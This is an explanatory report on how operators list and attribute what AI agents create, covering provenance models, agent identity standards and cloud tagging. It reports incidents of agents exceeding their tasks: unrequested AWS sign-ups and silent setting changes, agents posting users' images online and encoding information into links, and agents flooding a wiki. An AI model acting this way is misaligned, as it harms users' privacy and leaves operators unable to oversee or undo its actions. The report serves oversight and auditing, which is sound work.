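# Listing and attributing what AI agents create

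## Agent artifacts and why operators need a list of them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on files, programs and online services as well as produce text. The things an agent makes usually remain after it stops, such as files, running programs, changes to a code base, rented servers, accounts, and messages in other people's inboxes. An artifact is anything that exists or is different afterwards because of what the agent did. Auditors and system administrators have long kept lists of what people and ordinary programs leave on a company's machines. Keeping such a list is harder for agents because they choose their own steps, and the person who set the task often sees only the result.

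Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, a senior technologist at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a fault on his machine. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for services he had never requested from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and he was not sure what else it had touched. The husband of Solo.io's chief executive had a similar experience with Anthropic's model Claude, which repaired his computer but also changed some other settings without telling him. He found out days later. Both stories call for some caution, because Smith tells them in an article about agentdesktop, a free tool for monitoring agents that Solo.io released in September 2026 and hopes to build a paid product on. The company's own announcement, *Introducing agentdesktop*, also leaves out Posta's case. Still, it is ordinary for an operator to be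 in the position Posta describes, with the task done but no list of what else the agent did.

### How a tool call outlasts the session

The harness is the program around the model that gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls, and usually keeps the log. A session is one bounded run of an agent, from receiving instructions to stopping, and includes any sub-agents, which are other agents it starts to do part of the work. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

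*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles a little differently, separating the deployer, which operates an AI system and serves it to others, from the user who instructs it. When a coding agent runs on a laptop, one company may serve the model while a developer at another launches the harness, so it helps to decide early which of them keeps the list. The deployer can generally see every action the model requests, but an outside service, such as an image host or a cloud provider, sees only the requests that reach it and so can't supply the whole list by itself.

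A model produces only text, so every action must pass through the harness. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The harness runs the command with whatever permissions the harness has and returns the output as text for the model's next step. If the command writes a file, the file stays on the disk with no further link to the model. If it starts a program in the background, that program can keep running after the harness has closed. If it adds an entry to the system's scheduler, the scheduler will start a program again next week without any agent involved. Installing a single software package may write hundreds of files, so one line in a log can correspond to hundreds of artifacts.

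Calls to a cloud provider work similarly, except that the result sits on somebody else's machines and costs money. The harness sends a request with the operator's credentials, the provider starts a server and returns an identifier, and the server typically runs until someone sends another request to stop or delete it. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent assigned to scan a network that hobbyists run. In May 2026 it started five AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, for a job that a rented machine at $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours, and AWS later cut it to $1,894. A free account or a forgotten access key produces no bill to alert the operator.

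Agents can now also create the cloud accounts that servers run in. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can open an AWS account through tool calls, without needing a root user (the all-powerful login of a conventional account) or access keys. An operator who searches for stray servers only in the accounts they already know about will miss any in a new one.

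Suppose a small company asks an agent to add a weekly sales report to its website. When the session ends, the report is in place and there are 20 new artifacts: files, commits (saved changes to the code), background processes, cloud resources, messages, and an account with an outside service. The company asked for some of these. The rest are residue, meaning artifacts that weren't part of the requested result, and they include logs and temporary files that the harness writes for its own use. An inventory of the session would list all 20 artifacts, with the location of each and how to remove it.

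### What the list is for

The most immediate use of the list is revocation, which covers deleting an artifact, switching it off or cancelling the access it gives. Operators cannot revoke an artifact that is not on the list, because deleting a server requires its identifier, and cancelling a key requires knowing which key it is and which service issued it.

In September 2026, OpenAI had to deal with agents that had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The company identified 53 instances in which agents had posted images that users had put into ChatGPT to image-hosting sites. It had not known about the posts, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). The sites did not publicly list the links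 to the images, so an ordinary search was unlikely to find them. OpenAI worked with the hosts to remove most of the images, but some were still public when Mills wrote, and the company said that a full investigation could take months. A list of what agents create can also be too long for a team to compile by hand. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) relayed a separate report from the same day that the agents had created nearly a million links containing encoded information.

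Credentials are artifacts too, and *Introducing agentdesktop* describes long-lived keys and tokens scattered across configuration files, environment variables and operating systems, where they are hard to inventory, attribute and revoke. Solo.io is promoting a product, but the technical point is sound. Anyone who holds such a token can use it, so a leaked copy can still work long after the laptop it came from is gone.

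The other use of an inventory is to determine how long a session's effects last. Stopping the agent ends the session, but its artifacts can continue to have effects. In the sales-report example, a background process may still be running and an account may still be open. The session's influence is over only when all 20 artifacts are gone. If the company lists 15 of them and removes all 15, it cannot tell whether the other five remain, and it may not know that there are five. An unlisted artifact may also outlast every listed one, so the longest-lived entry on an incomplete list gives only a minimum for how long the effects will last.

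### What exists, who made it, and whether the list is whole

An operator who asks what an agent left behind usually wants to know what exists, who made it, and whether the list is complete. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the others.

In a 2026 case, OpenAI's agents began to write on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The wiki kept its own record of every change, so it was fairly easy to establish which posts and pages had existed.

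Public confirmation of who had made the posts took longer. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only after press reports and the researchers' findings had appeared in early September, although Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a September 10 Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reported that the agents had used more than 10 other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. The public list was therefore incomplete, even if all 17,000 posts were real and correctly attributed. OpenAI's internal list may have been longer.

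Some of this came from habit. OpenAI had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) largely as a research question for its publications, according to the company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. But a paper on a model's tendencies doesn't list what particular sessions left on particular sites. The company has since moved some way towards such a list with *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a disclosure page with entries from July 2026 onwards. The page covers a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what OpenAI now calls "agent spam", posts on other people's sites that may need cleaning up.

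Many operators do not even know which agents are running. Smith cites a March 2026 survey, commissioned by the identity company Okta, in which 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools that their employer had not approved, while 90% of executives were confident that they knew which AI tools were running in their organisation. Okta sells products in this area, and the survey covered tools, not what they leave behind. Still, operators who do not know that an agent is running will not look for the artifacts it leaves.

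Attribution, which ties an artifact to its agent, session and operator, can also fail when the records look good. Solo.io's tool attaches the user, the device and a label for the program to each request to a model. *Introducing agentdesktop* acknowledges that the label is only an assertion, because another process under the same login could request a different permitted label. The record would then show the right user and device but the wrong agent.

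Completeness is the hardest property of the list to verify, because the entries alone cannot show that nothing is missing. Checking for gaps requires comparing the list with another record. Tamper protection does not help much, since an unaltered log can still lack an event that nobody recorded.

### Visibility and the privacy objection

Systematic proposals for tracking agents predate these incidents. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that governing agents requires visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assessed three kinds of measure. Agent identifiers show whether an agent is taking part in an interaction and, if so, which agent. Real-time monitoring analyses the agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs record it for later. The researchers argued that identifiers go further than watermarks, which mark text, images or audio, because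 an identifier can also accompany an agent's request to an outside service. Many artifacts begin with such a request.

According to the paper, methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking. This makes it harder to stop an agent, which may mean stopping its sub-agents as well, and to list what it created. If a sub-agent writes its own log, someone has to join that log to the parent's, or the sub-agent's artifacts will seem to come from an unrelated source. Operators also have to join logs when a new session continues an earlier one's work.

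Chan and colleagues were also concerned with delayed harm. They give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, decides whom to hire and then assesses the people it hired. Bias in such a system could become entrenched in a company long before anyone noticed, and might be clear only from combined data on many companies. This is a reason to keep records well after a session ends.

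Their proposal, however, centres on what agents do, whereas an inventory lists what remains. If an agent started a server at noon and deleted it at one o'clock, the server would belong in an activity log but not in an inventory. The paper also concentrates on deployed agents, including those that a developer uses only internally, on the grounds that the scope of their effects may not be apparent during development. But OpenAI's agents were running in training and testing systems when they posted the user images, so a developer needs an inventory for those runs too.

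By 2026, auditability was an established principle in guidance for developers and deployers of agents, alongside traceable identity and least privilege, the older security rule that a program should have no more access than its job requires. In practice, auditability means keeping an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions that someone other than the operator can check later.

The main objection, which Chan and colleagues raised in their own proposal, is that records of what agents do are also records of what people ask them to do, and whoever holds them gains power over everyone in them. Deployers may have good reason to keep less, and Chan and colleagues note that some may decline to store what users type, out of respect for their privacy. They accept that visibility measures can be costly and raise privacy concerns, but argue that they are a necessary part of governing agents. They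 compare these measures to how employers supervise staff, shareholders audit managers and citizens obtain government documents. They do not call for immediate adoption, and they ask for more work on how to limit the damage.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Freedom-of-information laws let citizens examine a powerful body, whereas workplace monitoring lets a powerful body examine its staff, and agent logs held by a large deployer are closer to workplace monitoring. A better reply, for inventories, is that an entry needs the artifact's location, the session that made it and the way to remove it, but usually not the conversation that led to it. Missing records can also harm privacy. In the case of the 53 images, OpenAI could not ask a host to take down a user's picture until it knew the picture was there. But the objection still applies when an operator wants to check that the inventory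 is complete, because the obvious check is to compare it with a fuller log of everything the agent did.

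## Deciding what the list must cover

An inventory is complete only relative to the scope the operator has chosen. Leaving out a forgotten cloud server is a serious error if the scope is "everything the session left", but not if the scope is "everything on this laptop". Operators do better to choose the scope before they list anything, because afterwards it is tempting to limit the scope to whatever was easy to find.

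### A constructed session with 20 artifacts

The sales-report example gave little more than a total, so the examples from here on come from a more detailed session, also invented. A small company has a report that runs every night on an office computer, and an employee, Dana Reyes, asks an agent to move it to the cloud. The session takes three hours and leaves 20 artifacts.

| No. | Artifact | Where it is | How it came about |
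|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report script | Workspace folder, office computer | The agent wrote it |
| 2 | Configuration file | Workspace folder | It existed before; the agent edited it |
| 3 | Deployment script | Workspace folder | The agent wrote it |
| 4 | Test output | Workspace folder | The report script wrote it during a test |
| 5 | Memory note for later sessions | Home directory, office computer | The agent wrote it |
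| 6 | Session database | Home directory | The harness wrote it |
| 7 | Background server | Running on the office computer | The agent started it |
| 8 | Child process, detached from the server | Running on the office computer | The server started it |
| 9, 10 | Two commits | Code repository, office computer | The agent made them |
| 11 | Pull request (a proposal to merge the commits) | Company's code-hosting account | The agent opened it |
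| 12 | Virtual machine (a rented server) | Company's cloud account | The provider created it on request |
| 13 | Disk | Cloud account | The provider created it with the virtual machine |
| 14 | Storage bucket | Cloud account | The provider created it on request |
| 15 | Scheduled job that starts the report | Cloud account | The provider created it on request |
| 16 | Log group (a store for log messages) | Cloud account | The provider made it by itself when the job first ran |
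| 17 | API key for uploads to the bucket | Cloud account | The provider issued it on request |
| 18 | Service account (a login for programs) that owns the key | Cloud account | The provider created it on request |
| 19 | Email to a supplier, containing the key | Supplier's mailbox | The agent sent it |
| 20 | Comment reporting a bug | Another organisation's issue tracker | The agent posted it |

The memory note, the session database and the two leftover processes are clearly residue. The email, in which the agent asked the supplier to upload its daily price file to the new bucket, is harder to classify. Somebody had to make that request, but Dana never asked the agent to do it.

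### Where the boundary runs

A boundary around the office computer includes 10 of the 20 artifacts: the four workspace files, the note, the database, the two processes and the two commits. Extending it to all of the company's accounts raises the total to 18. The other two, the email and the comment, are on other people's systems, so only a boundary around the whole world includes them.

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew a narrow boundary to compare how much data different agent frameworks leave on disk. They declare a sandbox, a fresh workspace and home directory for each run, and count the bytes that the run added and that remain there afterwards. This includes hidden files in the home directory and what the framework stores for itself, and they use "residue" to mean only the latter. They exclude caches shared by several tasks but report their size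 separately.

That definition suits a storage benchmark, but an operator who may have to revoke things needs a broader one. It covers files that a run creates or enlarges, so it leaves out the two running processes and would also leave out a line deleted from a configuration file. Excluding shared caches is also risky for an inventory, because a package that one session installs there may later run in someone else's session.

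Most operators can search every machine and account they control, including any account opened during the session, so that is the workable boundary for the list. They can also add outside items they know about and mark that part of the list as possibly incomplete. A list limited to OpenAI's own systems, for example, would have omitted all the user images that the company's agents posted.

### Changes to existing objects

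The agent edited the configuration file but did not create it. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard data model for provenance, allows a changed thing to count as a new one. For example, a car in Boston may be one entity and the same car in Cambridge another, with the drive between them using up the first and producing the second. By the same reasoning, the configuration file before the session and the file after it are two entities, and the later one is a revision of the earlier.

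Deleting an edited file would break whatever relied on the original. Undoing the edit means restoring the old version, so the entry should say where that version is stored. The list should also include deletions, because an object that the agent removed is also "different" after the session.

The model allows more detail than an inventory needs. If the agent saved the report script 40 times, an operator could record 40 entities, but removal only requires comparing the state before the session with the state after it. W3C also defines a collection as an entity with other entities as members, so a software package with 300 files can be one entry, as long as one command removes them all.

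### Things that sub-agents and services make

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, divide the parties to a tool call into five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tool endpoints (the databases, file systems and online services that carry out the request). They argue that every action should be traceable to a human who delegated it. On that view, whatever a sub-agent makes belongs on the session's list. They also warn that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories, so a search for the main agent's login could miss what the sub-agents made.

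It is harder to decide which of the things that services create belong on the list. The disk clearly does, because the provider made it to fulfil the agent's request and it may go on costing money after the virtual machine has gone. No tool call mentions the log group, but it would not exist without the scheduled job, it may hold company data, and someone has to delete it separately. A sensible rule is to count anything a service made because of the session that holds data, grants access, costs money or can act again. The provider's own billing records would then stay off the list, as they are evidence about the session and the company couldn't delete them anyway.

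"Because of the session" is a claim about what would have happened without the session, and a log is rarely enough to settle it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance research on agents, sorts recorded links by origin. The software running the agent emits *instrumented* links as events occur, a person or a model works out *inferred* links afterwards, and the agent reports *declared* links, which the survey ranks as the weakest. The link between the virtual machine and the tool call that requested it is instrumented, but the link between the log group and the session is inferred, so the log group's entry should mark it as inferred.

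### How far to follow copies

Surapani and colleagues use separate graphs to track who passed authority to whom, and where content came from and can flow. Sub-agents belong in the first graph and copies in the second, which has no natural end. For example, the scheduled job writes a new report every night, an employee pastes last night's figures into a presentation, and a colleague forwards the slides.

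PROV has relations for these steps. A quotation repeats some or all of an entity, and a derivation transforms an entity, updates it or builds a new one from it. But W3C deliberately does not specify when a derivation exists. In its example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting would not normally count as derived from it. Operators therefore need their own stopping rule.

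One rule is to list every copy the session made and to record a listed artifact's output in that artifact's entry. The nightly reports then appear under the scheduled job, along with the folder that holds them, so the list does not grow each night. Copies that people make later stay off the list unless the content is sensitive.

For sensitive content, what the list must cover depends on whether cancelling the original disables the copies. The supplier has a copy of the API key and may have forwarded it, but once the company cancels the key, every copy is useless. Copies of a picture of a customer, however, all work as well as the original, so somebody has to find and delete each one.

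### Writing an artifact in PROV

PROV has three basic types. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts on entities, for example by using or generating them. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so PROV's agents include people and organisations as well as running software.

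Relations connect the three. `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` link an activity to what went in and what came out, and `wasDerivedFrom` links an entity to an earlier one. `wasAssociatedWith` links an activity to a responsible party, `wasAttributedTo` does the same for an entity, and `actedOnBehalfOf` links a delegate to the party it acted for. In the notation that W3C published with the model, the virtual machine looks like this:

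```
entity(ex:vm12, [ prov:type="virtual machine" ])
entity(ex:script3, [ prov:type="deployment script" ])
activity(ex:call57, 2026-11-12T15:42:08, 2026-11-12T15:42:31)
agent(ex:coder, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:dana, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
used(ex:call57, ex:script3, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:vm12, ex:call57, 2026-11-12T15:42:31)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:call57, ex:coder)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:coder, ex:dana, ex:call57)
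```

The first five lines name two entities, an activity and two PROV agents. The remaining four record that tool call 57 used the deployment script and produced the virtual machine, and that the coding agent made the call on Dana's behalf. If the company later deletes the machine, it can add a `wasInvalidatedBy` line with the time and the activity that ended it.

An operator who found the machine but no trace of the call could still write just `wasAttributedTo(ex:vm12, ex:coder)`, which W3C intends for cases where the activity is unknown or irrelevant. When two parties describe the same machine, PROV lets each put its statements in a named *bundle*, which is itself an entity with an author, so the harness's and the cloud provider's accounts can both be kept without merging them.

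Plain PROV does not explain why the agent made call 57, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it. The extension adds an `AIAgent` type, an `AgentTool` activity for each tool execution, and an `AIModelInvocation` activity for each call to a model. A model invocation uses a prompt and generates a response, and a `wasInformedBy` relation links the invocation to the tool execution that relied on it. An investigator could trace the virtual machine back to the tool call, then to the model call and the prompt that led to it.

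The worked example is an agent that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory are developing to help control a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a physics model scores the possible control settings and the agent chooses one, which then influences its choice for the next layer. If a layer comes out wrong, a query can trace the faulty decision back to the original sensor data and forward to every later layer it affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrated such queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, but did not test whether the graph was missing anything.

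Their software records a tool's inputs and outputs once a programmer adds a one-line marker to the tool's code. This captures what the tool returns but can miss much of what it changes. For example, a command may install a package and return only "done". The first version records only an identifier and a name for the agent, so an operator would have to add the session.

### What an entry needs

PROV's relations are in the past tense because they describe what has happened. An inventory is also a plan for what to do next, so it needs some fields that PROV has no built-in relation for. The operator has to add these as attributes. Nine fields are enough for most purposes. Here they are filled in for the virtual machine and the email, with invented details.

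| Field | Virtual machine (no. 12) | Email to supplier (no. 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Provider's server ID, vm-7f3a | Message ID, 8812@mail.example |
| Location | Cloud account "reports", Frankfurt region | Supplier's mailbox; copy in the company's sent folder |
| Creating action | Tool call 57, which ran the deployment script | Tool call 88, "send email" |
| Session | S-0412 | S-0412 |
| Responsible person | Dana Reyes | Dana Reyes |
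| Time | 12 November 2026, 15:42 | 12 November 2026, 16:37 |
| Expiry | None; runs until someone deletes it | None |
| Dependants | Disk (13) and scheduled job (15) | Supplier's daily uploads to the bucket (14) |
| Means of removal | Stop the scheduled job, delete the server by its ID, then check that the disk has gone | No recall possible; cancel the key (17) and write to the supplier |

W3C's *The PROV Namespace*, an index of the model's terms, allows a location to be as specific as a row or column, as well as a directory or a place on a map. Dependants are whatever would break or be left stranded if the artifact disappeared, and they largely determine the order of removal. Expiry is when the artifact will end on its own. If it has no expiry, "none" is more useful than a blank, which might only mean that nobody checked.

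The company has to decide who the responsible person is, because no record will determine it. In W3C's example of delegation, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but W3C's model doesn't specify to what degree. For an inventory, the best choice is usually the person who can approve an item's removal.

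*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case much like the email. An agent writes to someone on an employee's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed something it should not have. The case raises three questions, which are what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The nine fields help answer the first and last. They do not show whether the agent had permission to email a key to a supplier, so the creating action has to point to a log entry where an auditor can check.

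### Checking an entry for missing evidence

Software leaves fields blank, as people do. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, a layer of software between the model and its tools, that can detect these gaps. For each type of protected operation, a contract lists the kinds of evidence the record must contain, which can include the tool call, the permission decision, the outside provider's response and the audit record. Before the runtime contacts a provider, it saves a note of what it is about to do. Afterwards it classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown and links the evidence together. A completeness check then compares the evidence with the contract's requirements and names anything missing.

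Suppose the harness had crashed just after asking for the virtual machine. An ordinary log might show a failed call, and the company could conclude that no machine existed. Agent libOS would keep the saved note and mark the outcome "unknown", because the provider may have acted before the crash. It would not simply repeat the request, because that could create a second machine. An inventory should likewise keep an "unknown" entry until someone has checked with the provider.

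Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks and found a matching audit record for each of the 119 effects it produced, such as file changes and messages. The scripts fixed the agent's steps in advance, so the test measured record-keeping, not how a live model behaves. Zhang also says that complete evidence does not mean the action was safe, and that someone with direct access to the database could alter the records.

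The more important limit for an inventory is that the check examines one operation at a time, so it cannot detect that an entry was never made. The runtime does not capture effects from programs that bypass it, and it is not designed to record everything on the host machine. In the constructed session, the check could confirm that the evidence for creating the scheduled job was complete even though the list was missing the log group, which no operation had requested.

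## Giving agents their own identities and tagging what they create

An object is easiest to attribute when it is created. During a tool call, the harness can identify the session, the call and the person or process that started the session, and adding these facts to the request takes only a few characters. Someone who finds the object a month later has to work them out from timestamps and logs, and may have to guess.

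An operator can give the agent its own login, so that the agent's name appears in the logs of the services it uses, and can attach a tag that identifies the session to each artifact the agent creates. Doing both is worthwhile because many services delete old log entries while the artifact is still running, whereas a tag lasts as long as the artifact. The logs are still useful because they are harder to change than a tag, which anyone with the right permission can edit.

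### What a service's log shows

A service identifies a caller only by the credential sent with the request. So in the constructed session, the caller recorded in the cloud provider's log depends on which login Dana Reyes's agent uses.

| Login the agent uses | Name in the log | What the company can tell later |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own account | Dana Reyes | Somebody used Dana's login, either Dana or the agent |
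| One service account for all the company's agents | company-agents | Some agent made the request, but not which one |
| A credential issued for this session | coder, session S-0412 | Which agent and session; the company's own records show that Dana started it |

The top row shows what usually happens when nobody plans for attribution. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that services requiring a login attribute an agent's actions to the user by default. If Dana also created a storage bucket by hand that afternoon, her bucket and the agent's would look the same in the log. Some services identify users only by a pseudonym, so the bug report that the agent posted on another organisation's issue tracker might not be traceable to the company.

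*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains how companies end up with the shared account. They create agents as needed, perhaps one for each chat channel or code repository, and the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. So the agents share one credential, and a service cannot tell them apart. Carleton works at Anthropic but wrote the proposal as an individual, and it does not represent the company's position.

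Cloud providers can already issue a credential for each session. On AWS, a program can borrow a role (a set of permissions) for a limited time. It supplies a session name when it borrows the role, and CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, records that name with each later request. If the harness uses S-0412 as the name, the log entry for the virtual machine will include it. A program that then borrows another role can choose a new name, which would break the link to the original session. AWS therefore also offers a *source identity*, a value that stays the same each time the program changes roles. An administrator can refuse the role to any program that does not set one.

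An agent may also acquire an identity that nobody meant to give it. Cloud machines usually have a metadata service, from which programs on the machine can often get the machine's credentials. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that runs sandboxes, isolated environments in which coding agents work during training. The researchers found that sandboxes without a guard on outgoing traffic could get tokens for the metadata service, and that two of their four production campaigns had run without that guard. They deliberately did not test whether an agent could then get credentials. If one did, the log would show the machine's name.

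### An identifier for each agent

A model's name is too broad for attribution, because thousands of people may be using the same model at once. In 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed identifying the *agent instance*, meaning the model and its software as set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They compared such an identifier to a process ID, the number an operating system uses to tell one running copy of a program from another.

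The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on such identifiers. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. The model treats an agent as a *workload*, the industry's word for running software with a job to do, and applies existing workload standards to it. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, so the requirements may still change.

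The July 2026 text requires every agent to have exactly one identifier, written as a web-style address, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload's identity. The agent must also hold a credential cryptographically bound to the identifier, so a service can check that the caller controls that identifier. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The language model itself must never have access to credentials, because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or document could get it to reveal them.

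Kasselman and colleagues also call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. Anyone who has such a key can use it, and the key does not identify who they are. Dana's agent emailed a key to the supplier, so the log shows the same service account whether an upload comes from the supplier, the agent or anyone else with a copy. The rule that keeps credentials away from the model would have stopped the agent from emailing the key, but only if the harness also removed new keys from the provider's replies before the model read them.

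AIMS identifies the agent but not the session, which an inventory also needs. A company may keep the same coding agent for months, through hundreds of sessions. The draft lets a credential carry additional attributes, so the harness could include the session number. Otherwise, the company has to match the time of each request against its record of when sessions ran, which is unreliable when sessions overlap.

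Carleton adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The customer's administrator configures a service once to trust statements that the platform signs on the customer's behalf, so nobody has to register each new agent. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing the agent's identifier and some facts about it, such as its team and role. The service's authorization server checks the signature and issues a short-lived access token. In Carleton's example, the signed statement is valid for five minutes.

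Each agent in this scheme has an identifier, an arbitrary string such as 7f3d9a2e that never changes and is never reassigned to another agent. Agents also have readable names, but Carleton rules these out as a basis for attribution because people can change them. An old inventory entry that records the identifier and the platform that issued it will still identify the right agent, even if a different agent is now called "Support Triage Agent".

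The proposal is at an early stage, and its section on attribution is still a placeholder. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it excludes Dana's session, in which the agent acts for her. When a customer retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it, but the service gets no notice that the identifier is permanently out of use. Carleton notes that a retired agent's documents and other long-lived artifacts will need a new owner, but leaves that problem to others. An inventory that names a responsible person for each artifact already addresses part of that problem.

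People working on agent identity disagree about whether new standards are needed. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which tells the story of the AIMS draft from its authors' side, argues that the standards already exist and the remaining work is to combine them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list agent identity standards among the gaps that still need filling. The disagreement depends partly on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments where one organisation governs every agent, deployments where several organisations share rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. Dana's company can decide how agents log in to its own cloud account, but it can't make the supplier's mail system or a stranger's issue tracker recognise its agent identifiers, which are of little use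 where they aren't recognised.

### Where a delegation chain breaks

Dana delegates to the agent, the agent may delegate to a sub-agent, and one of them calls a service. To attribute the result, the company needs a record of every step. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens, works well for the first step. Dana logs in to the service's authorization server and approves the access. The server sends the agent a one-time code, and the agent exchanges the code and proof of its identity for an access token. Under AIMS, the token's `client_id` field identifies the agent and its `sub` (subject) field identifies Dana. If the service logs both fields, a single entry shows that the coding agent acted for Dana.

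A click in the harness's own window does not have the same effect. If Dana presses "allow" when the agent asks to create a server, the cloud provider never learns of it. Kasselman and colleagues require the harness to tie such confirmations to an authorization that the authorization server has issued.

Attribution often fails when the main agent starts a sub-agent to create cloud resources. If the main agent passes on its own token, the log shows only the main agent. If the sub-agent has a separate login, the log shows the sub-agent but not who started it. Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, can record both. The sub-agent trades its parent's token for a new one that keeps Dana as the subject and names the sub-agent in an `act` (actor) field, with any earlier actors nested inside. This works only if the authorization server supports the exchange, the harness requests it and the log keeps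 the `act` field.

Tools can also break the chain of attribution. If a tool forwards the agent's token to another service, that service's log records the tool as the agent. If the tool uses its own login instead, the log doesn't show the agent at all. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens, mainly because it makes them easier to steal. Here, too, the remedy is to exchange the token for a new one at each step.

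An agent can prove its identity when it opens an encrypted connection, but many companies route traffic through a proxy, which ends that connection and opens a new one to the service. The service then sees the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. If the agent signs each request, the signature can pass through the proxy to the service.

Even a perfect chain of tokens ends when the tokens expire. The scheduled job that Dana's agent created runs every night under a service account, so each night's requests carry that account's name and don't mention Dana or S-0412. The log group is even harder to trace because nobody requested it. The company can trace the job back to the session only if something in the account, such as a tag on the job, records where the job came from.

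Agents' actions are still hard to trace across companies. According to the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events but do not consistently represent who delegated to whom. A related IETF effort, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, aims to define shared formats for linking a user's intent, the chain of delegation and the resulting actions across organisations. Until services adopt formats like these, an operator has to keep its own record of the delegation chain and use the services' logs to confirm individual steps.

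### How tags and labels work

A cloud tag is a name and a value, such as `session = S-0412`, that the provider stores with a resource. Google Cloud and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, call the equivalent a label. Operators can search by tag, for example to list everything tagged S-0412. The tag does not change what the resource does.

Kubernetes shows the mechanism in a compact form. It runs programs in *pods*, each holding one or more containers (packaged programs isolated from one another), and every pod has a block of metadata. If Dana's company ran a pod for the session, the block might look like this:

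```
metadata:
  name: price-parser
  labels:
    session: s-0412
    agent: coder
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: v1
    kind: ConfigMap
    name: session-s-0412
    uid: 2f9c1e7a-4b1d-4c55-9a0e-7d3b8f6a1c20
```

The command `kubectl get pods --all-namespaces -l session=s-0412` would then list every pod with that session label in one Kubernetes cluster. Other clusters and other kinds of object need their own queries. Cloud tag searches often cover only one account or one region at a time, so an operator who searches only the Frankfurt region will not see a bucket in Ireland.

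The harness should add the tag to each request, because a model that is merely instructed to tag its work may omit the tag. A tag the model writes is also only a declared link, the weakest kind in the survey of provenance research by Wang and colleagues. The tag should contain a session number, not a description or Dana's name, because many people in a company can usually read the tags.

An administrator can have the provider enforce tagging by writing a permission rule that rejects, with an error, any request to create a resource without a session tag. A stricter rule also checks the tag's value. AWS, for example, can compare it with a tag on the login that sent the request, so an agent running under S-0412 can't label a server S-0398. The administrator can also deny agents permission to change session tags later, since an agent tidying up an account might otherwise remove them.

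These tags exist only in the cloud. A commit message can also hold a session number. For running programs, the harness can set an environment variable containing S-0412 when it starts the agent's commands. An environment variable is a named setting that programs normally pass on to the programs they start, so the background server in Dana's session would have it, and so would the child process that later detached from the server, unless one of them cleared it. The child process would be easier to find by this variable than by its name or its place in the process list.

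### What a search by tag misses

Dana's agent left seven artifacts in the cloud account. If the harness had added the session tag to every request that accepts tags, a search for S-0412 would return four of the seven: the virtual machine, the storage bucket, the scheduled job and the service account.

The API key is missing because this provider, like some real ones, does not support tags on keys. The disk is missing because the provider created it as part of the virtual machine and did not copy the machine's tags to it. The log group is missing because no request from the session created it.

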